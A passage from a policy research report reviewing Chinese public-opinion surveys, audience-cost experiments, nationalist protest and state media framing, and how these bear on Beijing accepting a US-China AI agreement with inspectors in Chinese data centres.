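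One question in the China Pulse survey, on how China should respond to continued American restrictions on chip exports, comes close to the bargain that a joint AI project might offer. Forty percent preferred to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need and whose supply China dominates. Another 35 percent preferred to invest more in China's chip industry, and 21 percent preferred to get around the restrictions through third countries. Only 4 percent preferred direct negotiations with Washington. The four shares add up to 100 percent, so people apparently had to pick one answer, and the other 96 percent don't necessarily oppose talks. But few people seem to think of a deal as the natural way to get American chips.

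Zeller summed up the attitude at a public event in March 2026, saying that "the Chinese public understand themselves to be living in a G2 world" (The Star, *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war*, 2026). He meant a world with two leading powers, and added that they expect the United States to accept it. Forethought's draft treaty, under which China would buy a minority share in a project that Washington controls, fits badly with that expectation. Mutual inspection under equal rules would fit it much better.

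### Do citizens punish an abandoned threat?

Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen (2021) ran experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults to test whether citizens disapprove of a government that backs down, and reported the results in *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*. The detailed figures here come from the study's 2018 preprint.

The first two waves, in February and October 2014, together had 3,261 respondents and copied a design that the political scientist Michael Tomz had used in the United States. Respondents read that Country A had sent its army to take over a neighbour. The researchers randomly varied whether a dictator or an elected government led the attacker, what the attacker wanted, how strong its army was, and whether its victory would hurt China's interests. They then told each respondent what the Chinese government did. In one version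 it stayed out. In the other four it backed down after threatening the attacker, displaying force, using force without losing any soldiers, or using force and suffering casualties.

When the government made a verbal threat and then abandoned it, disapproval was 12 percentage points higher than when it had stayed out. In Tomz's American experiment, the gap was 16 points. The Chinese figure comes mostly from the second wave, which had a gap of 14 points. The first wave's gap of 5.6 points could easily be due to chance, partly because fewer people took part in that wave.

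The two countries differed more when the government had taken action beyond verbal statements. The table shows how many percentage points higher disapproval was than when the government stayed out.

| What the government did before backing down | United States (Tomz) | China (Li and Chen) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened force | 16 | 12 |
| Displayed force | 16 | 7.5 |
| Used force without casualties | 23 | 6.8 |
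| Used force with casualties | 32 | 13 |

Americans punished their president more the further he had escalated. Chinese respondents did not follow this pattern, and Li and Chen suggest that these respondents gave their government some credit for showing its military strength. Each Chinese group had only about 650 people, so chance may explain part of the dip in the middle of the table. Chance is a less likely explanation for the large gap between the countries at the highest levels of escalation. That gap suggests that Chinese leaders have more room to retreat from a military confrontation than American presidents do.

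The added disapproval also came from different groups in the two countries. In the United States, an abandoned threat mostly turned approval into disapproval. In China, more of the added disapproval came from people who would otherwise have been neutral. The Chinese government's supporters mostly remained supporters when it backed down, and the small drop in approval could be due to chance.

### Do citizens punish a broken promise?

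Li and Chen doubted that Tomz's scenario suited China. American respondents could think of many times their country had intervened abroad to push back an invader, but Chinese respondents might think of Korea or Vietnam, where they saw the United States as the invader. In May 2015, Li and Chen therefore gave 2,114 people a scenario about a United Nations peacekeeping mission, a kind of operation China does take part in.

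Some respondents read that China stayed neutral and out of the mission. Others read that it promised peacekeepers and sent them, promised them but never sent them, or sent them and withdrew them midway. In every version the mission failed and the humanitarian crisis got worse. Disapproval was 7.3 points higher when China never sent the promised peacekeepers, and 10 points higher when it withdrew them, than when it stayed out. Disapproval was no higher when China kept its promise.

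That last result helps answer Kertzer and Brutger's objection that people may dislike the threat itself rather than the inconsistency. People in the peacekeeping experiment did not mind the commitment when the government honoured it, so most of the added disapproval must have come from the failure to follow through.

Li and Chen also asked people to explain their answers. Of the 256 people who disapproved of a broken promise and gave a usable explanation, 158 (62 percent) cited damage to China's international reputation and credibility. Another 49 said that the failed mission would hurt China's interests, and 33 thought taking part was the right thing to do. At the end of the survey, 78 percent of all respondents said that national reputation is very important and that countries must honour their commitments. About 17 percent said it depends on the situation, and 5 percent put national interest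 above everything else.

These experiments measured audience costs, the disapproval leaders face for backing down from a public commitment. If Xi accepted inspectors, he would mainly face disapproval of the concession itself, so Li and Chen's 12 points can't be used to estimate the reaction. That figure would be more relevant if Xi had publicly vowed to keep inspectors out.

### When retreat has economic benefits

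The closest evidence on how much approval leaders lose by conceding comes from the trade war with the United States. In August 2018 and January 2019, Yue (2021) presented more than 3,000 Chinese citizens with different hypothetical outcomes of the dispute, in which China either stood firm or backed down. *Harnessing the Masses* reports Yue's estimates of how much of the difference in approval came from concern about China's reputation for resolve and how much from concern about the economy.

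Concern for reputation increased support for standing firm, while economic losses reduced it. In August 2018, the economic effect was at most a fifth as large as the reputational one. By January 2019, after the trade war had fully escalated, it was about half as large, and approval of standing firm had fallen. Among doves, who viewed the United States more favourably, the two effects were nearly equal. Discussion in more than 500,000 posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, similarly moved from China's resolve to the economy and the prospects for a settlement.

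Yue's results suggest that people accept a retreat more readily when they can see what they would lose by holding out. This seems to conflict with the China Pulse survey, in which 62 percent would retaliate even at a cost to China's economy. But that question named no particular loss, and people may accept an abstract loss to the economy more willingly than the loss of their own job. An AI agreement would need benefits that ordinary people notice, such as jobs or cheaper products, and access to advanced chips might seem remote to most of them.

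American pressure could make Chinese citizens less willing to accept the same terms. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Johnston tested ways of calming the public after a concession and found that approval fell further when a leader had yielded to American military threats. Washington might therefore do better to offer a joint project as a benefit than to demand inspections under threat.

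### Who disapproves most

In Li and Chen's first two waves, disapproval across all the retreats combined rose by 14 points among people aged 30 and over but by only 4.9 points among younger people. Li and Chen suggest that patriotic education has made the young less critical of the government. If so, the education campaign that taught them about national humiliation may also protect leaders who compromise. China Pulse found a smaller gap in the same direction, with 63 percent of people over 40 supporting retaliation in a trade war, compared with 57 percent of younger people.

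Disapproval also rose less among party members (6.3 points) than among non-members (11 points). Li and Chen think this casts some doubt on Weeks's argument that insiders hold single-party leaders to account. But almost no party members could take part in removing a leader, and an ordinary member's answer to an online survey is weak evidence of what a general or a Politburo member would think.

The same pattern may exist in Russia. In an audience-cost experiment there, Smetana found that Russians also disapproved of empty threats, but that the effect was significantly stronger among opponents of the leadership than among its supporters. Russia is a personalist regime, so the result shows that citizens can dislike a retreat even where almost nobody can punish it.

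If most of the added disapproval comes from people who already opposed the leader, he loses little support by retreating. A retreat may still be dangerous if it gives those opponents a shared, patriotic reason to say they want him gone. Smetana's comparison would be hard to repeat in China, because few people could safely tell a stranger that they oppose Xi.

Most people also say they would do little if they disapproved. In the third wave, Li and Chen asked what people would do if they were dissatisfied with the government's foreign policy. Forty percent said they would do nothing, often saying that an ordinary person's opinion doesn't count, and another 15 percent had no complaints. About 17 percent would complain on social media and 11 percent would complain to the authorities. Only 46 of 2,063 people, or about 2 percent, mentioned protest.

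### A reason to stay in once China has joined

If people dislike broken commitments, they may also dislike China leaving a joint AI project. The peacekeeping experiment is a fairly close parallel, because in it China joined an international effort, contributed people and resources, and then withdrew. Respondents disapproved of that more than of never joining. Nationalist opinion could therefore make it harder for Xi to join a project and harder for him to leave once he has joined.

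This effect would probably be weaker for a project with the United States than for a UN mission. One of Li and Chen's respondents argued that promises mean little to powerful countries, since the United States had broken its own and remained strong. If the United States appeared to violate the agreement first, Chinese leaders could present their withdrawal as retaliation, and the public might approve. The mission in the experiment failed in every version, so some people may have blamed the withdrawal for the failure. People would have more reason to want China to stay in a working project that protected its interests than in a humiliating one.

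### How far to trust the answers

Li and Chen recruited from an online panel run by a Chinese market research firm, and their respondents were younger, more urban and much better educated than the population. About 90 percent of those in the first two waves had a college education, and about a quarter belonged to the party. These imbalances may bias the results in opposite directions, since college-educated respondents punished retreats more and party members punished them less. Internet users may also matter more to the government than other citizens, because their complaints spread more easily. China Pulse and CISS matched their samples to the population by age, gender and region, but a matched sample can still differ from the public in other ways, such as interest in politics.

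Another weakness is that respondents read only a paragraph about unnamed countries, without news coverage, censorship or friends to argue with. In a real dispute they would hear the government's excuses and perhaps a nationalist blogger attacking those excuses. Most of the experiments also concern armed force, and people may react differently to an agreement about data centres.

Respondents' fear of criticising the government is harder to correct for. Li and Chen are somewhat reassured that 40.7 percent of respondents in the first two waves disapproved of what the government did, which suggests that people felt free to criticise it. But criticising a hypothetical decision is much safer than criticising a real one by Xi. Preference falsification might also lead people to give the safe answer by calling the United States a threat when they privately admire it, or approving of a concession they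 privately despise. Surveys could therefore exaggerate hostility to Washington while understating anger at Beijing.

When people hide their criticism of the government, it distorts the results of experiments less than those of ordinary polls, but it can still make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose 30 percent of people disapprove when the government stays out and 50 percent disapprove when it backs down. If one in five critics in each group hides their opinion, the survey will show 24 and 40 percent, and the true gap of 20 points will shrink to 16. If people lie only when the government looks bad, the gap will shrink further.

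A list experiment better protects respondents' privacy. Researchers show half of them three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I would lose respect for leaders who let foreign inspectors into China." If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.0, about 40 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 25 percent agree when asked directly, the 15-point difference suggests how many hide their view.

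A person who agrees with all four statements in a list experiment reveals that he agrees with the sensitive one, so careful researchers choose harmless statements that few people would accept together. The harmless statements also add random variation, so the method needs many more respondents than a direct question for the same precision. A very frightened person may also not trust that the list hides his answer.

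None of the surveys and experiments described here tested whether Chinese citizens would accept foreign inspectors. The nearest result is from Chubb's survey, in which 61 percent of respondents supported sending China's maritime disputes to UN arbitration. They answered before 2016, when an international tribunal rejected many of China's claims in the South China Sea and Beijing refused to accept the ruling. Arbitrators also work abroad, whereas inspectors would enter data centres in China, so the survey is only weak evidence that citizens would tolerate inspectors.

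## How anger turns into protest, online and in the street

Few Chinese people tell researchers that they would protest over foreign policy, yet in autumn 2012 crowds demonstrated against Japan in more than 200 cities. Chinese police can usually prevent a demonstration that the leadership doesn't want, so every large nationalist protest raises the question of why the authorities allowed it. Jessica Chen Weiss has built a theory of Chinese diplomacy around that question.

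### The price of allowing a protest, and of stopping one

When an autocrat's colleagues meet in private, he needs another way to show foreigners that backing down would hurt him. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that he can do this by letting citizens protest where foreign diplomats can see them.

Allowing a protest is risky because the crowd may turn on the government. *China's Maritime Disputes in the East and South China Seas* (Weiss 2013), testimony to a US commission, notes that protests against Japan in 1985 gave way to complaints about corruption and calls for democracy in 1986 and 1989. China's previous two regimes, the Qing dynasty and the Nationalists, both fell to popular movements that accused them of being too weak to defend the country.

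Stopping a protest is also politically risky for the government, because the marchers say they are defending China. When police have blocked patriotic marches, critics have often called the government both unpatriotic and undemocratic.

Allowing protests and preventing them both carry risks for Beijing, so foreigners can learn from its choice. If it lets angry crowds gather, it accepts a danger to itself, so it probably cares a great deal about the dispute. Giving in becomes more dangerous once the crowds are out, which makes a tough position more believable. The foreign government may then make concessions, partly because it fears what the unrest could lead to. If Beijing instead keeps people off the streets, it accepts criticism at home to protect a relationship, so it probably wants a settlement.

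In 1987, Deng Xiaoping warned Japanese officials that if more difficult problems arose between the two countries, his government would be unable to explain them to the people or control the reaction.

Weiss's 2014 book *Powerful Patriots* applies the theory to anti-American and anti-Japanese protests between 1985 and 2012. According to Zuo's review of the book, it covers protests that the authorities prevented as well as those they permitted. A study of only the permitted protests would make the Chinese public look much harder to restrain than it is.

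### Belgrade in 1999 and the EP-3 in 2001

Weiss's 2013 article compares two crises with the United States. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said the bombing was a mistake. Demonstrations broke out across China, and on the first night protesters nearly overran the American embassy in Beijing and set fire to the consul general's residence in Chengdu. On the second day the Chinese government stepped in, providing buses for the students and choosing their routes.

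A senior diplomat who had served in the American embassy told Weiss in a 2009 interview that he or she thought Chinese leaders had misjudged how angry people were. In the diplomat's view, the anger was real and dangerous to Beijing, and leaders bused students to the embassy partly because students on foot might have stopped in Tiananmen Square to criticise the government. But the buses could easily be taken as proof that the government had staged the protest. The steps a government takes to keep a crowd safe make the protest look less sincere, and so weaken it as a signal.

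In April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter jet collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew after they landed on Hainan. Students again wanted to demonstrate, but this time the authorities told them to stay on campus and told the media to tone down their coverage. John Keefe, an assistant to the American ambassador, later wrote that the government had forbidden the protests and repeatedly stressed that the incident should not be seen as a major affair. Weiss concludes that this restraint reassured the new Bush administration while the two sides negotiated a face-saving compromise over the crew.

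Her evidence for what Americans believed comes largely from interviews with officials who were involved and from their published accounts, such as Keefe's. The 2013 article also cites an account by Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific in 2001, and studies by the Chinese analysts Wu Baiyi and Zhang Tuosheng. These witnesses were well placed, but many were looking back on a crisis whose outcome they knew. Messages written at the time would be better evidence of what officials inferred from the crowds.

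It's also hard to isolate the effect of the policing. In 2001 Beijing told the Americans directly that it wanted to limit the damage, so they might have believed this even if nobody had tried to march. The grievances differed too, since the 1999 crisis began with the bombing of an embassy and the 2001 crisis with a mid-air collision. China also had leverage in 2001 that it lacked in 1999, because it was holding an American crew. The two crises fit the theory well, but comparing them doesn't rule out these other explanations.

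### The anti-Japanese protests of 2012

The largest wave of protest in Weiss's research concerned the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands. Japan's government planned to buy three of the islands from their private owner, saying this would be less provocative than letting Tokyo's nationalist governor buy them. Activists from Hong Kong and Japan landed on the islands in mid-August, and nearly 60 demonstrations followed in Chinese cities. On 9 September, President Hu Jintao of China warned Japan's prime minister, Yoshihiko Noda, against the purchase, but Japan announced it the next day.

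Beijing then sent more patrols to the islands and allowed more protests. On 18 September, the anniversary of Japan's 1931 invasion of Manchuria, people demonstrated in more than 125 cities. The crowds in Beijing and Shanghai were fairly orderly, but many elsewhere were not. In Qingdao, rioters set fire to a Panasonic factory and destroyed a Toyota dealership.

In *The Political Geography of Nationalist Protest in China*, Wallace and Weiss (2015) counted 377 protests in 208 of 287 prefecture-level cities. Protest was more likely in cities where the state had done more to promote patriotism, where leaders were well established, and where there were many students and migrants, who often have the time and contacts to organise. It was less likely in cities with many unemployed graduates or ethnic minorities, where officials had more reason to fear that a march would spread to other grievances.

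Patriotic campaigns, people's ability to organise and local officials' nervousness all seem to have mattered. These are correlations, and cities with many students differ from others in many other ways. But they suggest that a protest in a particular city isn't always a message from the national leadership. Weiss told The Diplomat that the authorities watch Beijing and Shanghai especially closely, so a foreign diplomat who judges the national mood from those two cities could easily be wrong.

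In September 2010, after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near the same islands, the Chinese government kept protests small and assured Tokyo that it was doing so. Weiss thinks this may have led Japanese officials to expect similar restraint in 2012. Noda later admitted that he had expected some reaction, but not on that scale.

### When a protest turns on the government

Some of the 2012 protesters attacked government offices and demanded unpaid wages. Many carried portraits of Mao, which some observers saw as support for Bo Xilai, a Politburo member who had used Maoist imagery in his campaigns and fallen from power that year.

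Krosin and Shaver (2024), in *Media Freedom, Nationalist Protests, and Audience Costs*, model this danger mathematically. In their model, an autocrat in a dispute with a foreign enemy decides how heavily to bias the news. Citizens choose whether to follow the news and whether to protest. The enemy sees the size of the protest and either backs down or escalates. If the enemy escalates, the autocrat must fight or back down. Finally, the protest may turn against the regime.

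Two assumptions do most of the work. As a protest grows, the enemy becomes more likely to back down, but each additional marcher adds less pressure than the one before. The risk to the regime grows in the opposite way, slowly at first and then faster. If z is the share of citizens who protest, the autocrat's net gain from a protest is

Net gain = Σ × ψ(z) − π × θ(z)

Here Σ is the benefit to the autocrat if the enemy backs down, ψ(z) is the chance that he does, π is the damage from an anti-regime protest, and θ(z) is the chance of one. In one illustration, Krosin and Shaver set ψ(z) to the square root of z, θ(z) to z squared, Σ to 0.8 and π to 1. With those numbers, protests of different sizes give these results:

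| Share of citizens protesting | Chance the enemy backs down | Chance the protest turns on the regime | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| 16% | 40% | 2.6% | 0.29 |
| 36% | 60% | 13% | 0.35 |
| 64% | 80% | 41% | 0.23 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | −0.20 |

The net gain is highest when about 34 percent of citizens protest. If an anti-regime protest would do twice as much damage, the best size falls to about 22 percent. The numbers are invented, and no real protest involves a third of a country. The table also lets the autocrat choose the size of the protest, whereas in the full model he can influence it only through the news. But the general lesson, that a leader may want some protest and still fear a large one, is plausible.

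Krosin and Shaver call nationalist protest a "blunt" tool because it always endangers the regime, and a "soft" one because even the largest protest an autocrat can safely allow may not sway the enemy. They also conclude that citizens ignore news they know to be heavily biased, so an autocrat who wants bigger protests has to make the news more honest.

In the model, the chance that a protest turns on the regime depends only on the size of the protest, and conceding doesn't raise it. Yet Krosin and Shaver argue in their text that crowds may turn on a leader because he backed down, which is an important risk for anyone considering a deal with Washington. They give the example of Hu Yaobang, the Communist Party's general secretary in the mid-1980s. Many people thought the government had responded weakly to the anti-Japanese protests of 1985, further protests turned against the regime in 1986,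 and senior officials then removed Hu. His rivals had other complaints about him, so it's hard to say how much the Japan issue contributed.

Azerbaijan in 1992 is a clearer case. After Armenian forces captured the town of Khojaly and killed hundreds of civilians, crowds in Baku demanded a stronger response. President Ayaz Mutallibov seemed conciliatory and suggested that the opposition was exaggerating the death toll. Protesters called for his resignation, and he was out of office within a week, even though he had been preparing a counter-offensive. But Azerbaijan was a new state losing a war, and its president had far less control over the police than Xi has.

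### From the street to the screen

The 2012 wave appears to have been the last large nationalist street protest in mainland China. In Good Authority's *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*, Weiss writes that under Xi the government has used the media to stir up patriotic feeling over the South China Sea but kept it online. Police stopped people from demonstrating against the Philippines in 2012, and against Vietnam in 2014 after rioters there killed several Chinese workers.

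Evidence about more recent years is thinner. China's latest quarrel with Japan, over Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, would have been an obvious occasion for protest. Global Times' *Some Japanese citizens apologize in front of Chinese embassy in Tokyo* (2026) covers a small rally in June by Japanese people who wanted better relations. In December, People's Daily Online's *Tokyo cannot shirk responsibility for right-wing provocations at Chinese Embassy* (2026) condemned anti-Chinese demonstrations after a killing at a Tokyo subway station. Both articles are about crowds in Tokyo, and they are weak evidence that Chinese cities stayed quiet, since state media have little reason to report a march that police broke up. But a wave of protests like the one in 2012, with riots and a burning factory, would be very hard to hide.

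In some ways, online anger suits the government better than street protest. It doesn't directly damage property, and censors can delete a post more quietly than police can clear a square. In *Gripped by Fear*, Stevens (2025) links the party's tight control of online speech to its fear that people will demand freedoms it can't give them. But social media also help people organise. The Diplomat's interview with Weiss describes an online petition against American arms sales to Taiwan in 2010 that vanished soon after users called for street protests.

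If people no longer protest in the street, the signal that Weiss describes should weaken, because an angry post is much less dangerous to the government than an angry crowd. But it might not weaken if, as Chubb (2026) argues in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, vivid displays of mass anger can strengthen an autocrat's threats by drawing foreigners' attention to them and making them seem more serious. Earlier theories imply that public opinion strengthens threats only if the autocrat is politically vulnerable or willing to risk street protests, but Chubb argues that neither condition is necessary.

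The opposing government must also believe that the threat will end if it gives in, or it gains nothing by doing so. Chubb thinks the Chinese state provides this assurance when foreigners can see it managing the public's anger, since a government that can calm people down can also keep its side of a bargain.

The main case in *Chinese Nationalism and the "Gray Zone"* (Chubb 2021) is Scarborough Shoal, an atoll in the South China Sea that both China and the Philippines claim. In April 2012, Philippine sailors boarded eight Chinese fishing boats there, found endangered clams and corals, and apparently planned to detain the crews the next day. Two Chinese patrol ships arrived first and blocked them. The standoff lasted two months, until the Philippines withdrew its ships ahead of a typhoon and left China in control.

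For most of April, Chinese officials spoke fairly mildly. In early May, China sent more ships and began to keep Philippine boats out. A few days later a vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, warned that China had made "every kind of preparation" in case the dispute grew, and state media coverage surged. Searches for the shoal on Baidu, China's main search engine, rose to four times their April peak, and the dispute became the leading topic on Weibo for about a day. People organised petitions, boycotts, hacking attacks and a few small street protests.

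Officials then pointed to this anger as a warning. A foreign ministry spokesman said on two consecutive days that the Philippines had provoked a strong reaction among the Chinese people. The English-language *Global Times* cited public opinion in an editorial that raised the possibility of a military clash. By 12 May the tone had changed. The foreign ministry announced that talks had resumed, the defence ministry denied preparing for war, and a nationalist newspaper told readers they needn't follow the issue so closely.

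Chubb's timeline is good evidence that public anger didn't cause China's tougher policy, because most of the anger came several days after the policy had changed. The evidence that the anger helped make the Philippines retreat is less decisive. Chubb cites remarks by Philippine leaders suggesting that it influenced them, but they had other reasons to retreat. China had far more ships, was holding up imports of Philippine bananas, and had suspended package tours to the Philippines.

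Vivid anger may also make China's critics abroad less willing to compromise. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026), a survey-based study of how people abroad judge China's determination in a crisis, found that those who already disliked China were more likely to see it as resolved. Chubb warns in a summary of the study that this could harden their opposition to compromise. If Beijing used public outrage to seek better terms in an AI agreement, it might mainly convince American critics that no agreement was worth having.

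### Who controls the crowd?

In Weiss's theory, Chinese officials allow or stop nationalist protests to suit their diplomacy, but they do not fully control the anger behind them. Some observers think instead that the state manufactures the protests, while others think angry citizens push the state into tougher positions.

When anti-Japanese protests broke out in about two dozen cities in October 2010, some banners called for multiparty competition and complained about the cost of housing. The state would hardly have included such criticism of itself if it had simply manufactured the protests. Many of the 1999 protests also began spontaneously. Weiss argues that officials often stage-manage demonstrations to keep them from getting out of hand, so signs of organisation don't prove that the anger is fake.

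Weiss's testimony describes many protests that the authorities prevented, which suggests that citizens were not pushing the state, since police should then often have failed to stop them. In 1990 and 1996, when Japanese activists built lighthouses on the disputed islands, Beijing wanted good relations with Tokyo and kept demonstrators off the streets. In September 2010, it closed an activist forum and summoned organisers to "drink tea" with the police. A month later, schools in Changsha made students attend extra weekend classes so that they couldn't join a protest.

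The government's choice to allow or stop protests best explains why similar anger led to large protests in some years and almost none in others. In 2005, for instance, activists in China and abroad started an online petition against Japan's bid for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. China's big web portals promoted it, and police in the main cities knew of the planned marches but let them happen. The police also told leading activists to stay at home and advised Japanese diplomats to move their cars. After three weeks the authorities ended the protests. Weiss thinks that ending them would have been much harder if Beijing hadn't taken a tough line on Japan's bid and been able to claim a diplomatic success.

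The protests of October 2010 are harder to explain as a show of resolve. Japan had released the fishing captain on 24 September, so Beijing already had what it most wanted and had little obvious need to show resolve three weeks later. Many observers thought it was letting people vent their anger. Weiss doubts that venting helps a government that can't also point to a victory or a tough response, and says it's unclear how far the leadership authorised these protests. Local officials may have made their own decisions, as the city-level results for 2012 would suggest.

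The signalling theory is also hard to disprove. Under the theory, Beijing shows resolve when it allows a protest and offers reassurance when it stops one, so an analyst who already knows the outcome can fit almost any case to it. A stricter test would be to use the state of Beijing's negotiations to predict, before protests begin, which ones it will permit.

Dated orders to police and editors would help to distinguish the three explanations. Orders to organise marches before the public had shown much interest would suggest that the state manufactured the protests. A surge in searches and posts before any official coverage, followed by police losing control and a tougher policy, would suggest that citizens were pushing the state. Orders that changed with the diplomacy while public anger stayed about the same would support the valve explanation. Outsiders rarely see such orders, so most of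 the evidence comes from timing and from foreign diplomats, who can describe how they understood Beijing's behaviour but can't establish what Beijing intended.

### Stopping a protest as a way to reassure Washington

Much of the research on protest concerns threats, but Weiss's theory also applies to cooperation. The closest precedent is the June 2008 agreement between China and Japan to jointly develop resources in the East China Sea. Police limited the protest outside the Japanese embassy in Beijing to a dozen closely watched activists. Others posted an open letter to the military commission and the national legislature, accusing the government of sacrificing Chinese interests. The authorities told the website to delete the letter or be shut down. Opposition nevertheless continued online and in private.

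Suppose nationalists called for marches against an AI agreement that let American inspectors into Chinese data centres, and police stopped the marches. Washington would have some reason to believe that Beijing was serious about the agreement, because Beijing would be accepting criticism at home to protect it. A government that wanted to get out of the agreement would do better to let people march and cite their anger as its excuse.

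This reassurance works only if American officials can see it. If censors hide the terms so well that nobody tries to protest, they will learn very little from the absence of protest. Secrecy may therefore protect Xi from a backlash but deprive him of a way to show good faith.

Stopping a protest must also be politically risky for Chinese leaders if it is to reassure Washington. Xi's tighter control of the police has probably made it less risky than it was in 2001, at least in the short run, so it should now be less reassuring. If Xi could easily have prevented a march outside the American embassy, allowing it would suggest that he wanted the confrontation, but Washington would learn little about whether the public could punish him for compromising.

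American negotiators could also repeat Japan's mistake of 2012 and assume that because Beijing has held back protesters before, it will always do so. Weiss warns that restraint hurts Chinese leaders politically at home, and that the damage may become too great if the other side doesn't show restraint in return. In an AI agreement, reciprocal inspections might limit that damage by giving Chinese officials something to show the people they had kept from protesting.

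## How the leadership prevents or calms a backlash

Beijing has easier ways to avoid a backlash than having police turn students back from an embassy. It can keep a concession out of the news, delete discussion once word gets out, tell the public how to understand the deal, and offer people something that feels tough. Researchers have tested several of these tools on Chinese respondents, mostly in the context of territorial and trade disputes.

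### Keeping a concession out of the news

In 2018, China's propaganda authorities told the media how much to report about the trade war and what to say, according to leaked instructions. High-ranking state outlets could publish their own news and editorials, while local and online outlets had to reprint state reports. Chung (2025), in *Strategic Censorship?*, looked for similar control in coverage of World Trade Organization (WTO) legal disputes, in which governments accuse each other of breaking trade rules.

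China had faced 45 of these complaints and brought 21. Chung collected articles that 116 Chinese newspapers published between 2002 and 2020 and matched 3,657 of them to particular disputes. The table shows the estimated chance that a newspaper would cover a dispute, after adjusting for the industry, the year and other features of the case.

| Dispute | Party newspapers | Commercial newspapers |
|---|---|---|
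| China accuses a country other than the US | 88% | 74% |
| A country other than the US accuses China | 44% | 34% |
| China accuses the US, or the US accuses China | about 80% | about 70% |

Chinese newspapers were about half as likely to report a case when another country accused China as when China made the accusation. When the other country was the United States, who accused whom made almost no difference. Chung thinks that readers might believe a neutral country's complaint and worry that their government had broken the rules, but would dismiss an American complaint as a political attack. Reporting some foreign criticism also makes the state press look more honest.

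American disputes may be bigger news, but that wouldn't explain why newspapers covered China's complaints against other countries much more than those countries' complaints against China. The difference in coverage between American and other disputes was also larger in party newspapers than in commercial ones, and American newspapers showed no comparable pattern. However, China brought most of its complaints against the United States, so the figures in the table's top row are based on few disputes.

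Chung also gave 1,656 Chinese adults a short text about the WTO, and most of them then read an invented news story. People who read that the United States was suing China rated free trade 0.17 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who read that China was suing the United States. They also rated international institutions 0.18 points less important. The differences were about half as large when the story was about the European Union, and could easily be due to chance. The gap between the American and European results could also be due to chance, so the experiment is only modest evidence that readers care who the accuser is.

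Chung studied accusations rather than concessions, but an AI agreement would produce accusations once it was running. If American inspectors accused China of hiding chips, Chinese newspapers could report this as a hostile attack, and readers might turn against the agreement instead of their own government. If inspectors from a neutral country made the same accusation, editors would be safest ignoring it. Neutral inspectors might therefore be harder to discredit, although admitting them might be less humiliating.

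### Deleting the discussion

If news of a concession gets out anyway, censors can make it harder to find and share. Chung compares censorship to a tax because it adds to the effort of getting information without necessarily removing it. Most people won't make that effort for a subject that barely interests them, and rules for counting chips may be such a subject.

"Trade war" was the most censored term of 2018 on WeChat, China's largest social media platform. Chung also found that newspapers gave little coverage to the many WTO disputes of those years, and that party newspapers accounted for a growing share of that coverage. Beijing had also toned down coverage during the spy plane crisis of 2001, but editors now seem to have less freedom to begin with.

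Censorship can also hide the reasons for a compromise. In spring 2025, after raising its tariffs on American goods to 125 percent, Beijing said it would talk only once Washington removed its own. Vice Premier He Lifeng then went to Geneva for talks while the American tariffs were still in place. According to the news site Domino Theory, foreign media had discussed the harm the tariffs were starting to do in China, but Chinese media had not.

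That silence helped China look strong, but Yue's results on economic losses suggest that it left the public with less reason to want a settlement. A government that hides its losses can't easily use them to justify a concession. In an AI deal, Beijing would face this choice over chips. Telling the public that Chinese laboratories badly needed American chips would help explain why Beijing was accepting inspectors, but it would also be an admission of weakness.

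### Setting the official frame

When the leadership can't or doesn't want to hide a deal, it can tell people how to think about it. In *How government-controlled media shifts policy attitudes through framing* (2021), Pan, Shao and Xu use a simple model of how this works. A person's attitude to a policy is the sum of how he rates each of its features, multiplied by how much weight he gives that feature:

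Attitude = Σ (rating of a feature × weight of that feature)

Persuasion changes how people rate each effect of an agreement, while framing changes only how much weight they give it. Suppose a man rates an AI agreement +4 for access to chips and −5 for its effect on national dignity, because he finds its inspectors insulting. If he gives dignity 70 percent of the weight and chips 30 percent, his attitude is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 5, or −2.3. If repeated news coverage of chips raises their weight to 70 percent, his attitude becomes 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 5, or +1.3. He now supports the agreement, although his two ratings have not changed.

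Pan and colleagues tested framing by showing 830 people two-minute videos in the style of China's main evening news. One set was about the dispute with the Philippines in the South China Sea, on which Beijing has taken both hard and soft positions. A conciliatory video talked about trade and shared prosperity, a tough one called China's territory sacred, and a third gave only background facts. The same academic appeared in all three so that the choice of expert wouldn't affect viewers' reactions.

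On a three-point scale, the conciliatory video moved viewers about 0.15 points towards cooperation, and the tough one moved them about 0.3 points the other way. The two effects were closer in size on a broader set of nine foreign policy questions, at 0.19 and 0.26 standard deviations. Both videos shifted the opinions of nationalists as well as less nationalistic viewers, and many of the study's effects lasted at least 48 hours. State television can therefore probably soften opinion as well as harden it, though perhaps not as easily.

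Each viewer in the experiment saw the dispute framed in only one way. Pan and colleagues argue that this resembles following the news in a country where the state controls the media, because people resist a new message only if something reminds them that it conflicts with what they already believe. A viewer who hates foreign supervision might accept a report about chips and prosperity until a nationalist blogger mentions the old customs service.

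Frames may also have less effect when people have heard them before. The experiments in *Framing Foreign Aid* gave Chinese respondents the usual official reasons for sending aid abroad, and on average these did not change support for aid. Support was already high, probably because people had been hearing these reasons for years. Frontier AI agreements are a newer subject, so an official frame might have more effect, at least at first. But it would compete with the frame of national humiliation, which Chinese schools have taught for decades.

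### Crude slogans

Much Chinese propaganda is far less subtle than these videos. In an April 2016 experiment reported in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang showed each of 598 participants either one of three real examples or nothing. One example was a gushing poem to Xi Jinping by an editor at the official news agency Xinhua. Another was an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the party. The third was a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers had liked a state television gala that Chinese internet users had widely ridiculed.

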